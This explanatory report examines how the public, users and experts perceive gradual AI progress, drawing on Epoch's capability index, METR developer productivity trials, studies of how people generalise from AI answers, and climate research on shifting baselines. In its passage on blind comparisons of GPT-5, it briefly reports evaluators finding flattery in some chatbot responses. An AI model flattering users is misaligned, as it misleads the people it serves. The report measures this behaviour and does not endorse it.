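# How people recognise, or miss, gradual progress in AI

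## What gradual progress in AI looks like

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve through frequent releases, most of them only modestly better than the one before. Over a few years, these improvements add up to a large change. People may recognise that change early, late or not at all, which matters because expectations about AI shape what individuals, companies and governments prepare for.

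A *capability* is something an AI system can do, such as finding a fault in a program or translating a contract. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it in March 2023, but it is far from one now. Researchers compare models with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is MirrorCode, which the research institute Epoch AI built with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Models must rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

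A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. METR uses a measure with more headroom, called the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate (50% unless said otherwise). A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs.

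### A common scale for models

Since benchmarks saturate so quickly, it is hard for any one of them to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Epoch's solution is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that combines many benchmarks. The method, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, which is its ECI. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is then

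$$\text{expected score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

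The formula also shows how much progress a saturated benchmark can hide. On ARC-AGI, a 14-point gain in ECI from 140 to 154 raises the expected score from 25% to about 86%. The same gain from 160 to 174 raises it from about 95% to just under 100%. Someone who followed only that benchmark would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark results alone. It does not use release dates, so the method does not build in an upward trend. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. These numbers are arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, Epoch explains, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points went roughly with a doubling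 of METR's time horizon, so steady gains on the index corresponded to exponential growth in the time horizon.

### Small steps and large totals

Seven models from March 2023 to November 2026 outline the series. The first five scores and their 90% intervals come from Epoch AI. The last two scores come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* and follow a change in scoring method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

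| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Points above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 16.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by definition | 23.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 36.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | – | about 43 |
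| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | – | about 48 |

GPT-5 scored about 3 points above o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, and about 24 points above GPT-4. It was a small step for someone who had switched to o3 in the spring of 2025, but a step about eight times as large for someone who had last tried GPT-4. Both could describe the release accurately and still seem to contradict each other, unless they said which model they were comparing it with.

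Jaeho Lee, a researcher at Epoch, measured how long each model stayed at the top of the index, and The Decoder reported his results in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*. GPT-4 led for about a year, and the second-longest run, o1's, lasted just over three months. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

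Many of these changes of record-holder were too small to establish with confidence from the index alone. In Epoch AI's table, Claude 3 Opus scores 0.3 points higher than GPT-4, but the uncertainty interval around each score is several points wide. Among reasoning models (models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer), 13 held the record in turn between September 2024 and June 2026. The median gain from one to the next is about 2 points, while the interval around a recent score extends about 3 points either way. Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026 by less than a point, and its interval overlaps almost completely with that of GPT-5.5 Pro, the previous leader. Yet the twelve gains add up to 26 points, far more than measurement error could explain. Someone who compared each model only with the one before it could reasonably have doubted half of the gains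 and so missed the total.

Epoch's newer scoring method quantifies this kind of doubt. Bogaart and colleagues give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 99% that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature. A second Epoch AI analysis dates the change to April 2024, with a rise of about 8 points a year before and about 15 after, but warns that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. The timing doesn't settle the cause. METR's time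 horizons also began to grow faster in 2024, which makes it less likely that the speed-up is an artefact of one index.

The most recent scores are higher than the trend implied. The frontier rose 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then another 24 in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart and colleagues call the Fable score notable but stress that it is a single data point. Shortly afterwards, the commentator Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches it. Two models released close together are still weak evidence for a faster trend.

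The index can misstate a model's abilities. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes its score overstate what it can do. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download) do this more aggressively. Developers may also be selective in the scores they publish about their own models, a problem Epoch reduces by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. A single number also hides how a model's abilities vary across fields, so a specialised system can be excellent in its field and still have a low ECI.

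### Four questions that people run together

The index describes models but doesn't cover how people perceive them. Someone could say that AI has hardly changed for at least four reasons. They may not have encountered the current systems. They may have encountered them without noticing a change, or noticed a change but not considered it an advance. Or they may have accepted that it was an advance but extrapolated from it badly.

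Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that near-daily AI use had more than doubled. But people who use AI often may not be using a frontier model. According to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most tasks and smaller models for routine ones. A customer who follows that advice will rarely use the model that set the record in November.

People can also use a better model without noticing the improvement. Zvi judged that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and that the difference shows on long, difficult or complex tasks. If the older model already handled a user's requests, the user will see little improvement from a better one. Something similar happens with images. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a finding that US adults correctly identify pictures from early versions of the image generator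 Midjourney about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Once viewers can no longer tell a generated image from a photograph, they can see almost no further gains in realism.

Deciding whether a change counts as an advance requires judging what matters, and informed people disagree. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, according to Zvi. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, though definitions differ. In the same month, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index, on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee. Both verdicts can be right if the model is far ahead on some tasks and short of professional quality on others,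 which is presumably why Mollick also used the phrase "jagged AGI". People also discount advances for reasons that have less to do with the machine's shortcomings. An example is the *AI effect*, the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

People can encounter, notice and count advances in AI and still misjudge future progress. For example, someone might have followed AI closely through 2023 and taken GPT-4's year in the lead as the field's normal pace. In early 2024 they would have expected slow progress, just before the pace on Epoch's index nearly doubled. Professional forecasters have also made errors about AI, even though tracking its advances is part of their work.

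The distinction is useful because each failure has a different remedy. Access to a current model helps only people who haven't used one. A side-by-side comparison with an older system helps those who have used a current model but see no change. Disputes over what counts as progress are easier to resolve if the parties agreed on a test beforehand. Poor projections need better arithmetic or a better record of past rates. A survey answer such as "AI is not improving much" isn't enough to tell which remedy would help.

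### Crediting machines with too much

People also make the opposite error. The standard example is ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 1966. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a prepared reply, changing words such as "my" to "your". A sentence about the user's mother might produce a request to hear more about the family, although nothing in the program represented what a mother or a family is. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase that invited the user to go on.

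Users nevertheless attributed understanding to ELIZA. Weizenbaum recalled in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so she could continue in private. This one anecdote can't show how common the reaction was, but it suggests that knowing a program is only a program may not be enough to prevent it. The tendency to read understanding or feeling into a machine's output became known as the *ELIZA effect*.

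Unlike ELIZA, current models have many real abilities, but people can still overestimate them by assuming that one skill implies others. A person who sees a model solve a hard mathematics problem may assume that it can also run a project, keep track of its own mistakes or do an accountant's job, because a human with the first skill could usually learn the others. Epoch AI's trial on staff tasks gives reason to doubt that inference, and to doubt that a high ECI proves a model can replace an employee. People can also overestimate future progress after one impressive release, which is weak evidence that progress has permanently accelerated.

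Recognising progress means estimating it correctly, so greater enthusiasm about AI doesn't show that people are recognising it better. A campaign that persuaded everyone to think more highly of AI would help people who had underestimated it but further mislead the rest.

### The public, users and experts

"The public" here means all adults in a country, whether or not they use AI, usually as sampled in a representative survey. "Users" are people who use AI systems themselves, at work or at home, on free or paid versions. These two groups overlap more as AI use spreads. "Experts" are people who research or build AI or study its effects professionally. Surveys define experts differently, some by publication record and others by employment, so a report of expert opinion should include the definition used. Experts are not necessarily good at forecasting, so some forecasting studies recruit *superforecasters*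 as a separate group. These are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, who may know little about AI when they begin.

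## Which systems and which tasks people see

People who judge AI from their own experience have usually tried one or two products, on whatever tasks they needed done at the time. The accuracy of their judgment depends on which model the product ran, how long ago they tried it, what they asked it to do, and what they concluded about tasks they never tried.

In April 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode, which lets users speak with the chatbot, ran on a much older and weaker model, although many people would expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one available. A user who asked voice mode for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, got the answer April 2024. That matches the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that year.

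Suppose someone tried voice mode that spring and heard it fumble an easy question. They would be right that the product was weak. But if they concluded that AI in general still couldn't answer easy questions, they would be judging the field by a model about two years old. They might also assume that a system that fails easy questions must fail hard ones, which is often false. If they didn't try again for a year, they would be relying on an even more outdated picture of AI.

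### Karpathy's argument

Willison was responding to a post by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI. Karpathy thinks many people who disagree about AI are talking past each other because they have used different systems. As The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarises his view, some people tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed an opinion from its silly mistakes. Others use the latest models (at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6) for professional work in programming, mathematics and research. They run these models in tools such as Codex and Claude Code, which let a model work through a whole set of program files by itself. Karpathy noted that Codex could spend an hour coherently restructuring an entire code base in the same month that voice mode was failing simple questions.

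Karpathy gives two reasons why recent gains are so uneven. The first is that reinforcement learning needs a signal of whether an output succeeded. Programmers can write tests that a piece of code either passes or fails, so a computer can reward successful attempts without a human judge. It is much harder to write such a test for the quality of an essay or advice. The second reason is that technical work is worth more to business customers, so AI companies put more of their staff on it.

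If Karpathy is right, a better subscription fixes only part of the problem, because someone who pays for the strongest model and uses it to draft emails still sees it on the tasks where it has improved least. His post is an informed observation, but he belongs to the enthusiastic camp and doesn't measure how large either camp is. It is also unclear how long the pattern will last. The Decoder mentions rumours from 2025 that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that would have extended this kind of training to every field, but nothing concrete had appeared by the time of Karpathy's post.

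OpenAI's figures suggest that few people used its stronger models before GPT-5. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users had to pick a reasoning model from a menu. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router, software that automatically sends harder questions to a reasoning model. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% (quoted in Willison, 2025). Among Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, it had risen from 7% to 24%. These daily shares don't measure how many people had ever tried a reasoning model, but most people's everyday impression of ChatGPT clearly came from other models.

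In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router, which switched models automatically, for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. They could still select a reasoning model by hand. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience, The Decoder reports. The standard model has kept improving, though. By mid-2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* listed GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model for everyday work, as the default for everyone who logs in. So people who use the default text product see improvements but stay behind the frontier, and voice mode is an extreme case of this lag.

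### The same complaint fifteen months earlier

In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, an essay for TIME, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) argued that AI progress was continuing but had become invisible to most people. He was writing in January, after several news outlets had reported that AI was slowing down. OpenAI had just announced o3, which made large gains on some of the hardest benchmarks, but many mainstream news sites hadn't mentioned it.

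Lovely's evidence came mostly from benchmarks that few people have reason to care about. In June 2023, the best model barely beat chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 passed human experts on them in September 2024, and o3 scored another 10% higher in December. On SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix real bugs in open-source software, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. People who don't do graduate-level science or maintain software would have no reason to notice either change. They would still run into false statements and basic reasoning failures, which Lovely expected sceptics to keep publicising.

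Lovely and Karpathy agree that people miss progress on tasks they never attempt. Karpathy adds that many people use old models, and he explains why progress favours some tasks over others. Lovely worries more about the consequences, since policymakers who see only the errors may ignore the progress. He allows that the year's hidden improvements might not match the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. TIME later removed one piece of his evidence, a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, after MIT retracted it. People who follow AI closely can also accept a claim too quickly because it fits what they expect.

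### How far out of date an impression is

A rough calculation shows how much the version and the date matter. Let $r$ be the pace of progress at the frontier, $t$ the time since a person last used AI, and $g$ the time by which the product's model already trailed the frontier on that day. Then

$$\text{error} \approx r\,(t+g)$$

The best models have recently gained about 15 points a year on Epoch's ECI, so someone who used the best model a year ago and hasn't looked since is about 15 points behind. Someone who used voice mode in April 2026 was already about 30 points behind, because its model was about two years old. Someone who last tried a free product six months ago, when its model was a year behind the best, is now about 22 points behind.

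Epoch's scores provide a check on the formula. It predicts a gap of 17.5 points between o3 (April 2025) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), and the actual gap is 15.4. It predicts a gap of about 16 points between GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), and the actual gap is 19. An estimate that is off by 2 or 3 points is accurate enough to distinguish a small error from a large one.

If 5 points still correspond roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, a 15-point gap means three doublings, so the current model can complete tasks about eight times as long as the model the person remembers could.

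This overstates the error for some purposes. The ECI averages over many benchmarks, so someone who only wants help with recipes may have missed very little that matters to them. The formula also assumes the person judged the old model correctly when they used it. Research on how people generalise from a few answers gives reason to doubt that.

### Generalising from a few answers

An AI system's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at another. Its ability can vary sharply between tasks that look similar or equally hard to a human, which researchers call a *jagged frontier*. In a well-known case, ChatGPT could pass a business-school exam but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that users can't see in advance where a model is strong or weak. How much they gain from it therefore depends partly on whether they happen to find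 the areas where it is reliable.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people judge a language model's ability on questions they haven't seen it answer. Each participant first estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and were asked whether they wanted to revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

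For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about the other. When it did, the changes were regular enough for a statistical model to predict. A wrong answer had a predicted 46% chance of changing someone's belief about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. One mistake in voice mode is therefore likely to change a person's opinion more than one success.

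Successes can mislead people too. Among the models in the study was Llama-2 70B, which worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. People who saw the correct answer became more confident that it would get the arithmetic right. To see which models invite this mistake, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched the models' real answers:

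$$\ell_\alpha(y,b)=yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $b$ is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that it will be right. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and $\alpha$ sets how much the doubt counts. When $\alpha=1$, the score suits someone who will use a model whenever it is more likely than not to succeed. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at this setting, 0.569. When $\alpha=99$, the score suits someone who needs to be 99% sure. GPT-4 came last at this setting with 0.379, and Alpaca, a far smaller model, had the top score, 0.392. People had become overconfident in the more capable system, and this mattered most where mistakes were serious.

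The differences at the strict setting are small, and the beliefs in this last step came from the statistical model, not from people who had watched GPT-4 work. The finding also rests on reactions to single answers, whereas most users see many. It still shows that a better model can leave people with a less accurate idea of what it can do.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose a reason in *Human Learning about AI*. They think people expect AI to find hard what humans find hard. To test this, they gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how many humans failed it. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that humans find harder. This relationship was about half as strong as in their predictions for humans, but there should have been none. Participants also lost more confidence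 in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

This way of thinking leads people towards using AI for everything or for nothing. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw the result each time. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and a human manner, 55% of participants had found this policy by the end, and 34% chose the AI for both kinds of problem. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% chose the AI for both. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact percentages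 are uncertain. But the participants had seen dozens of results, so more experience doesn't always correct the error.

Outside the laboratory, the same researchers showed parents some mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The mistakes were all equally useless as answers, but some were ones a person might make and others were strange. For example, if a parent asked which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat would be an understandable mistake, and a discussion of baby food would be a strange one. After seeing understandable mistakes, 49% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% after seeing strange ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so some of these parents turned down a good product because its rare mistakes looked odd.

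A more recent experiment found the effect less clearly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new task, where success would earn them 50 cents. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors on easy diagrams did lower one survey measure of how well people expected AI to perform for them.

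The two sets of results are compatible. Every task in the diagram study was of the same kind, and participants saw a summary of the tool's errors before they bid, so its weak spot was easy to learn. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unhumanlike tool if they can predict it, much as they accept a calculator that can't write a sentence. Users of a general chatbot get far less help predicting its errors. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

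### What people saw in GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after weeks of publicity. Reactions on social media were muted, and Stokel-Walker (2025) describes confusion and anger that OpenAI had removed older models people had grown attached to. Within a week, Fortune published a guide for underwhelmed readers, *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?* (Smith, 2025). According to The Decoder, the AI critic Gary Marcus thought the launch might make even insiders doubt the industry's strategy of building ever larger models.

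GPT-5 was far ahead of GPT-4 on the ECI, and people who had never chosen a reasoning model should have gained the most from it. But part of the reaction to its release had little to do with capability. Altman admitted that the router had broken for part of the first day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" than it was (quoted in Willison, 2025). People who tried it that day and didn't return got a false impression of the model. OpenAI also had to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, who had missed its manner more than its knowledge.

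Blind comparisons remove the influence of publicity and attachment because evaluators don't know which model they are judging. Surge AI, which sells training data and human evaluations to AI developers, ran one with 490 paid evaluators and 850 conversations. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. The 5-point gap could easily be chance, since the margin of error is about 6 points, although Surge AI calls it a clear preference. It is safer to conclude that evaluators saw no overall improvement.

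The choice of tasks explains much of this. Surge AI used the chat version of GPT-5 and asked for personal topics, such as sensitive life advice, venting and casual chat, leaving out science and advanced reasoning. Evaluators found flattery problems in 9% of GPT-4o's responses and 2% of GPT-5's, but they also found GPT-5 stiffer and more robotic. Which model is better depends on whether a person wants comfort or practical advice.

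An anonymous developer also built a public website where anyone could compare the two models blind. VentureBeat reports that the results people posted were split. Visitors chose whether to take part and whether to publish their result, so the split is weak evidence about users in general. Like the other comparison, the site tested GPT-5 without its reasoning mode. Both comparisons fit Karpathy's account, since people who didn't know which model was which could barely agree on the better one for everyday conversation, but neither covers the technical work where he says the progress has occurred.

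### Do heavy users see more clearly?

Professionals who program with the latest models every day don't base their view of AI on old versions, old impressions or undemanding tasks, which is a reason to trust their judgement. The best test of that judgement comes from METR, which compared the effect experienced programmers believed AI had on their work with its actual effect.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A computer then randomly allowed or prohibited generative AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, and most used the code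 editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and logged how long they spent on every task, with or without AI.

They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But according to their own logs, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were also wrong, even with a detailed description of the study. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

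One likely reason for the error is that developers do each task only once, so after finishing one with AI, they have to guess how long it would have taken without it. Parts of the work may also have felt easier without being faster.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the study that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five of them contributed. Several were specific to the setting. The developers knew their projects very well, and the projects had strict quality standards and averaged over a million lines of code. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The result therefore doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general, even in early 2025. The trial also didn't test whether developers could tell a better model from a worse one, which someone could do even if they misjudged how much time AI saved them.

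METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The trial had data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, from the first trial | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, newly recruited | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

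Both newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of any change, mainly because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI probably helped most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was likely larger than its estimates. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have put off other developers.

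Developers apparently had some sense of which tasks suited AI, even if they couldn't judge how much time it saved. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent analysis of the same data, TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save substantial time.

In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. METR asked about speed and value separately, because AI can greatly speed up work that adds little value, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project hardly needs. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated the gain in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. On one wording, respondents put the gain in value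 at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

The estimate for March 2025 falls within the period of the first trial, when developers were slower with AI. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because different people took part and value isn't the same as time. But the trial gives good reason to doubt such self-reports, and METR doubts them too. Its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample is another weakness, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

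Heavy users have seen more of what current AI systems can do, but they don't reliably judge how much those systems help them. Such errors can reduce what people gain from better AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a theoretical model of workers who share tasks with AI. In it, people who overrate the system may cut their own effort so far that a better AI makes the joint results worse. People who underrate it still benefit from improvements, but more slowly. The model doesn't show how often either happens in practice.

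Lovely described a widespread feeling in early 2025 that chatbots had hardly improved since GPT-4. At the end of that year Sharon Goldman, who covers AI for Fortune, found people in Silicon Valley frustrated that the public still thought progress had stalled. A user who says progress has stalled may be describing their own experience accurately, as the blind comparisons of GPT-5 suggest. They may be mistaken, though, if they assume that models also haven't improved on tasks they have never tried.

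Goldman also warns against treating all scepticism as ignorance. Many people worry about their jobs, their living costs or a data centre near their home, and she considers their doubts a rational response to what is at stake. Showing them a more capable model would not address those worries and might make them worse.

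## Why steady change is hard to notice

Someone can use a current model every week for demanding work and still not notice that AI is improving. One possible reason is *baseline shift*: people update what they count as normal, so they judge each change against the recent past. A programmer who was amazed in January when a model fixed a bug unaided may expect this by March and complain in June about the bugs it misses, even if the model has improved throughout.

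The best evidence on whether people miss gradual change comes from climate research. The usual illustration, a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils, is false. A healthy frog tries to get out when the water becomes too warm, though this doesn't show how people respond to gradual change.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used Twitter to measure how long people continue to find unusual weather worth mentioning. The study counted the posts about weather in each county and week, among 2.18 billion posts from the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. It then compared each week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990.

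People commented more on temperatures that were unusual for the place and season. After a county had unusually cold weather for more than five years in a row, however, the cold no longer drew extra comment. This is consistent with people judging temperatures against the weather of two to eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most. Unusual heat seemed to stop drawing extra comment even sooner, though the estimates for heat are less precise.

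People had apparently stopped remarking on weather that still affected them. Moore and colleagues tested whether people had adapted by measuring the mood of posts that didn't mention weather. Extreme temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure.

The researchers then applied this moving baseline to climate projections for a high-emissions future. Warming over this century is very large compared with the fixed average for 1981–2010, but a typical year is only slightly warmer than expected under the moving baseline, and about a quarter of years are cooler.

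People may notice a warm winter without posting about it, and news coverage may also influence what they post. Moore and colleagues found some link between recent local temperatures and belief in climate change, but they consider that result preliminary.

### From weather to AI

Applying these findings to AI is an inference. A direct test would follow the same people through several model releases and ask what change they noticed, but there seems to be no such published study. *From tools to thieves* (2025) comes closest. It tracked the metaphors people used for AI over time, such as "AI is a tool" or "AI is a thief", and inferred from them how warm and competent people thought AI was. But perceived competence can rise because of news coverage or more frequent use, so a shift in metaphors doesn't show that people noticed better models.

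Vision researchers have studied *slow change blindness*, in which people fail to notice a picture changing gradually. According to *A novel semi automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, one earlier study found that people detected more changes in later trials, perhaps because they had learned to look for them. But a chatbot that improves over months is very different from a picture, and nobody can see its old and new versions in one view.

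A small model shows what baseline shift would do if it worked the same way for AI. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its values. Suppose that capability rises by $g$ points a month, and that each month a person's baseline closes a fraction $k$ of the previous month's gap between the two. If $N_t$ is the gap in month $t$, which stands for how novel AI feels, then

$$N_{t+1}=(1-k)N_t+g$$

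The gap stops changing when the monthly gain equals the amount the baseline catches up, which happens at

$$N^*=\frac{g}{k}$$

If $g=1.25$, which matches the recent rise of about 15 points a year on Epoch's ECI, and $k=0.25$, the felt novelty settles at 5 points. Starting from no gap, it reaches 4.8 after a year, when capability has risen by 15 points. After five years, capability has risen by 75 points and the felt novelty is still 5.

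In this model people feel only a change of pace. If the monthly gain doubles to 2.5 points, novelty climbs from 5 to 7.9 within three months and then levels off at 10. People would notice the acceleration for a while and then get used to the faster pace too. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a statistical method that combines results from many benchmarks detected a doubling in the pace of progress about as quickly, after about three months. Unlike the feeling of novelty, an index also records total progress.

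Taking a break from AI makes progress easier to notice. Someone who stops using it for a year and keeps the same baseline returns to a gap of 20 points, four times what a regular user notices. The regular user knows more about current models but may be less struck by how much they have improved.

All of this depends on how fast people adjust. With $k=0.25$, the baseline is always four months behind. Moore and colleagues estimated that the baseline for weather lags by at least two years, which is short compared with the pace of climate change but long compared with the pace of AI. At the recent pace of AI progress, a two-year lag would leave a gap of 30 points, more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and people would not find progress dull. Baseline shift can therefore hide AI progress only if people adjust to AI much faster than to weather. This is plausible, because many people use a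 chatbot every day while a given week of the year comes once a year, but it is the part of the argument that most needs a direct test.

### Why yes-or-no changes stand out

How a trend is presented also affects how large it seems. Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at Princeton, was looking for local effects of climate change when she learned that the town's lake now rarely froze hard enough for skating. *Informing the Boiling Frog* recounts that the town had had no dramatic floods or fires, but old newspapers and long-term residents described the loss of a winter tradition. She and her colleagues wondered whether warming is easier to see in a lake that either freezes or doesn't than in a temperature record.

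For *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues recruited 799 people and told them about a fictional town with cold winters. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the rest saw a graph of whether its lake froze each year over the same period. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends, so neither group saw better evidence of warming.

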